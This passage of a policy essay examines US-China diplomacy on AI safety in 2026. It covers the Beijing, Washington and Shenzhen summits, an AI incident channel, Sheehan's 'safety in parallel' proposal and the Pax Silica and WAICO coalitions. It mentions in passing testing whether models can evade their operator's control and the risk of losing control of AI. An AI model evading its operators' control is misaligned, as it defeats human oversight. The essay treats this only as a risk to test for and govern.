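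Two measures might limit the damage. Werbach suggests joint research on digital fingerprints, which could help investigators identify the model behind an attack. MacCarthy's proposed checks at model-sharing sites would catch some dangerous models before most people downloaded them. Neither measure requires dividing the world into spheres of influence, and both would work better if the United States and China cooperated.

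### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The first official dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, produced little. Knight and Singer say the United States sent technical experts who wanted to discuss its risks, while China sent diplomats who were more concerned with foreign policy and chip controls. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

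Trump and Xi revived the talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026, when they agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They also agreed to "strategic stability", but Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and found that they used the term in different senses.

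The two sides discussed AI again during trade consultations in September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Asia Times expected the Washington summit that followed to focus mainly on the risks of advanced models and the protection of intellectual property. It also reported a claim in Chinese media that Washington wanted talks because China had gained so many AI partners at Shanghai in July. That cannot fully explain the talks, since the two leaders had agreed to a dialogue two months before the Shanghai signing.

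At the September summit, the United States and China agreed to establish an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the next exchange was set for November, and the two militaries separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

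The White House called the new forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese text refers only to AI. More seriously, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each government would tell the other. Without agreement on these points, an American official might expect a warning about a dangerous model, while a Chinese official might use the channel only after an attack.

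On 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he hoped to build a risk-notification channel with China and exchange methods of testing large models, according to the Phoenix media group's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (凤凰网, 2026). This suggests that the channel the two countries had agreed on in September was not yet working.

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report of his remarks, mentions no agreement on testing methods or on how to run the incident channel.

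Bessent's wording was ambiguous because he spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". A ship's automatic defence against an incoming missile would fall under the first phrase but perhaps not the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

| Summit in 2026 | What the leaders agreed | What remained unclear |
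|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | To hold a dialogue between governments on AI | Who would take part and what they would discuss |
| Washington, September | A regular AI Dialogue and a channel for incidents | What counts as an incident and what each side must report |
| Shenzhen, November | Human involvement in military decisions, according to Bessent | Which decisions it covers and how anyone would check |

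None of these agreements requires a developer to test a model, delay a release or admit an inspector. But they show that the two governments can talk about safety while they compete. The Commerce Department tightened chip restrictions the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said competition would not affect the military understanding. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

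### Safety in parallel

Sheehan (2026) argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that binding agreements are probably out of reach for now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks to protect its own security, whatever the other does. The two countries would share some information about emerging threats and how to test for them, including tests of whether a model can help create a new pathogen or evade its operator's control.

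Sheehan accepts that some safety research also makes models more capable, so he would judge each exchange by weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. A technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable would probably be worth sharing even with an adversary. But experts would have to estimate those percentages, and the two governments may disagree about whether a given technique improves safety or capability more.

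The exchange would also help each side understand what the other is doing. If American officials know nothing about Chinese testing, they may assume that China is taking no precautions and press their own developers to move faster. By asking technical questions, they can learn whether Chinese officials have thought seriously about a risk, though the answers can't prove that those officials will act on it. Sheehan thinks Americans could also learn from China's system for registering and testing models, without copying its censorship.

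This approach is easy to coordinate because it requires little enforcement. It addresses the risk of losing control of AI fairly well, since each government has a strong interest in controlling its own country's systems. It does less to stop a company from taking risks for profit or a terrorist from misusing a downloaded model. Sheehan admits that it might not be enough.

He also insists that the talks must not become a way for China to trade better safety for more American chips. A country that tests its models only as a concession is unlikely to test them well, so the choice of negotiators matters. A commentary from Fudan University, citing Reuters, says that trade teams now coordinate the AI talks and that the dialogue will probably lean towards trade. Trade officials meet often, which helps keep the channel open, but their job includes bargaining over chips.

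An agreement on spheres of influence would create the same temptation. Washington might offer to leave some countries to Chinese suppliers if Beijing tightened its safety rules. Beijing could agree quickly, but it would then have a reason to relax the rules whenever an American company won a contract in one of those countries.

### What Pax Silica and WAICO could contribute

Neither coalition's main stated work deals with catastrophic risk. Pax Silica is mostly about supply chains. WAICO's purposes include keeping AI safe, but the priorities SESEC lists do not include testing models for dangerous abilities. WAICO has barely begun its work, and either coalition could take on such testing later.

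Pax Silica includes countries that make essential parts for AI chips, so its members could help track large shipments and prevent a banned developer from obtaining more computing power. WAICO could train officials in countries with few AI specialists, teaching skills such as how to report an incident or test a model before a ministry uses it.

These contributions would be more useful together. A Kenyan official who discovered an attack might need help from a Chinese model developer and an American cloud company on the same day. If the State Department made countries choose one coalition, some would lose half of that help. Countries in both coalitions could also pass warnings and testing methods from one to the other, as Knight and Singer hope Britain's AI Security Institute will do between the United States and China.

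### What would change if the markets were divided

The rivalry between the United States and China would make catastrophic risks harder to manage even if American and Chinese companies sold AI in every country. The two governments would still want AI for intelligence and war, and their developers would still race to build better models. Open weights are a separate problem that would remain even if the two powers were friends.

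Dividing the markets would mainly affect third countries. Each could have a clearer patron to call in an emergency, but fewer companies would watch for misuse there, and developers would face less pressure to make models that pass both powers' tests. Having fewer parties involved would help most with rules about large foreign data centres, but Washington can already influence those data centres through its chip exports without conceding any market.

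Two powers can stay out of each other's markets without a written agreement, but a rule for testing AI models needs exact terms. Developers have to know which models it covers, what the test is and what counts as a failure. Trump and Xi would therefore need an explicit safety agreement even if they left the division of markets unspoken.

Washington's withdrawal from a market would not oblige Beijing to supervise it. If the United States quietly stopped contesting Madagascar, Huawei might sell a data centre there without the Chinese government promising anyone that it would monitor how people used it. The nuclear superpowers restrained client states when they saw a danger to themselves and had enough leverage to act. A larger share of Madagascar's cloud market might give Beijing some leverage, but Beijing would still need a separate reason to use it.
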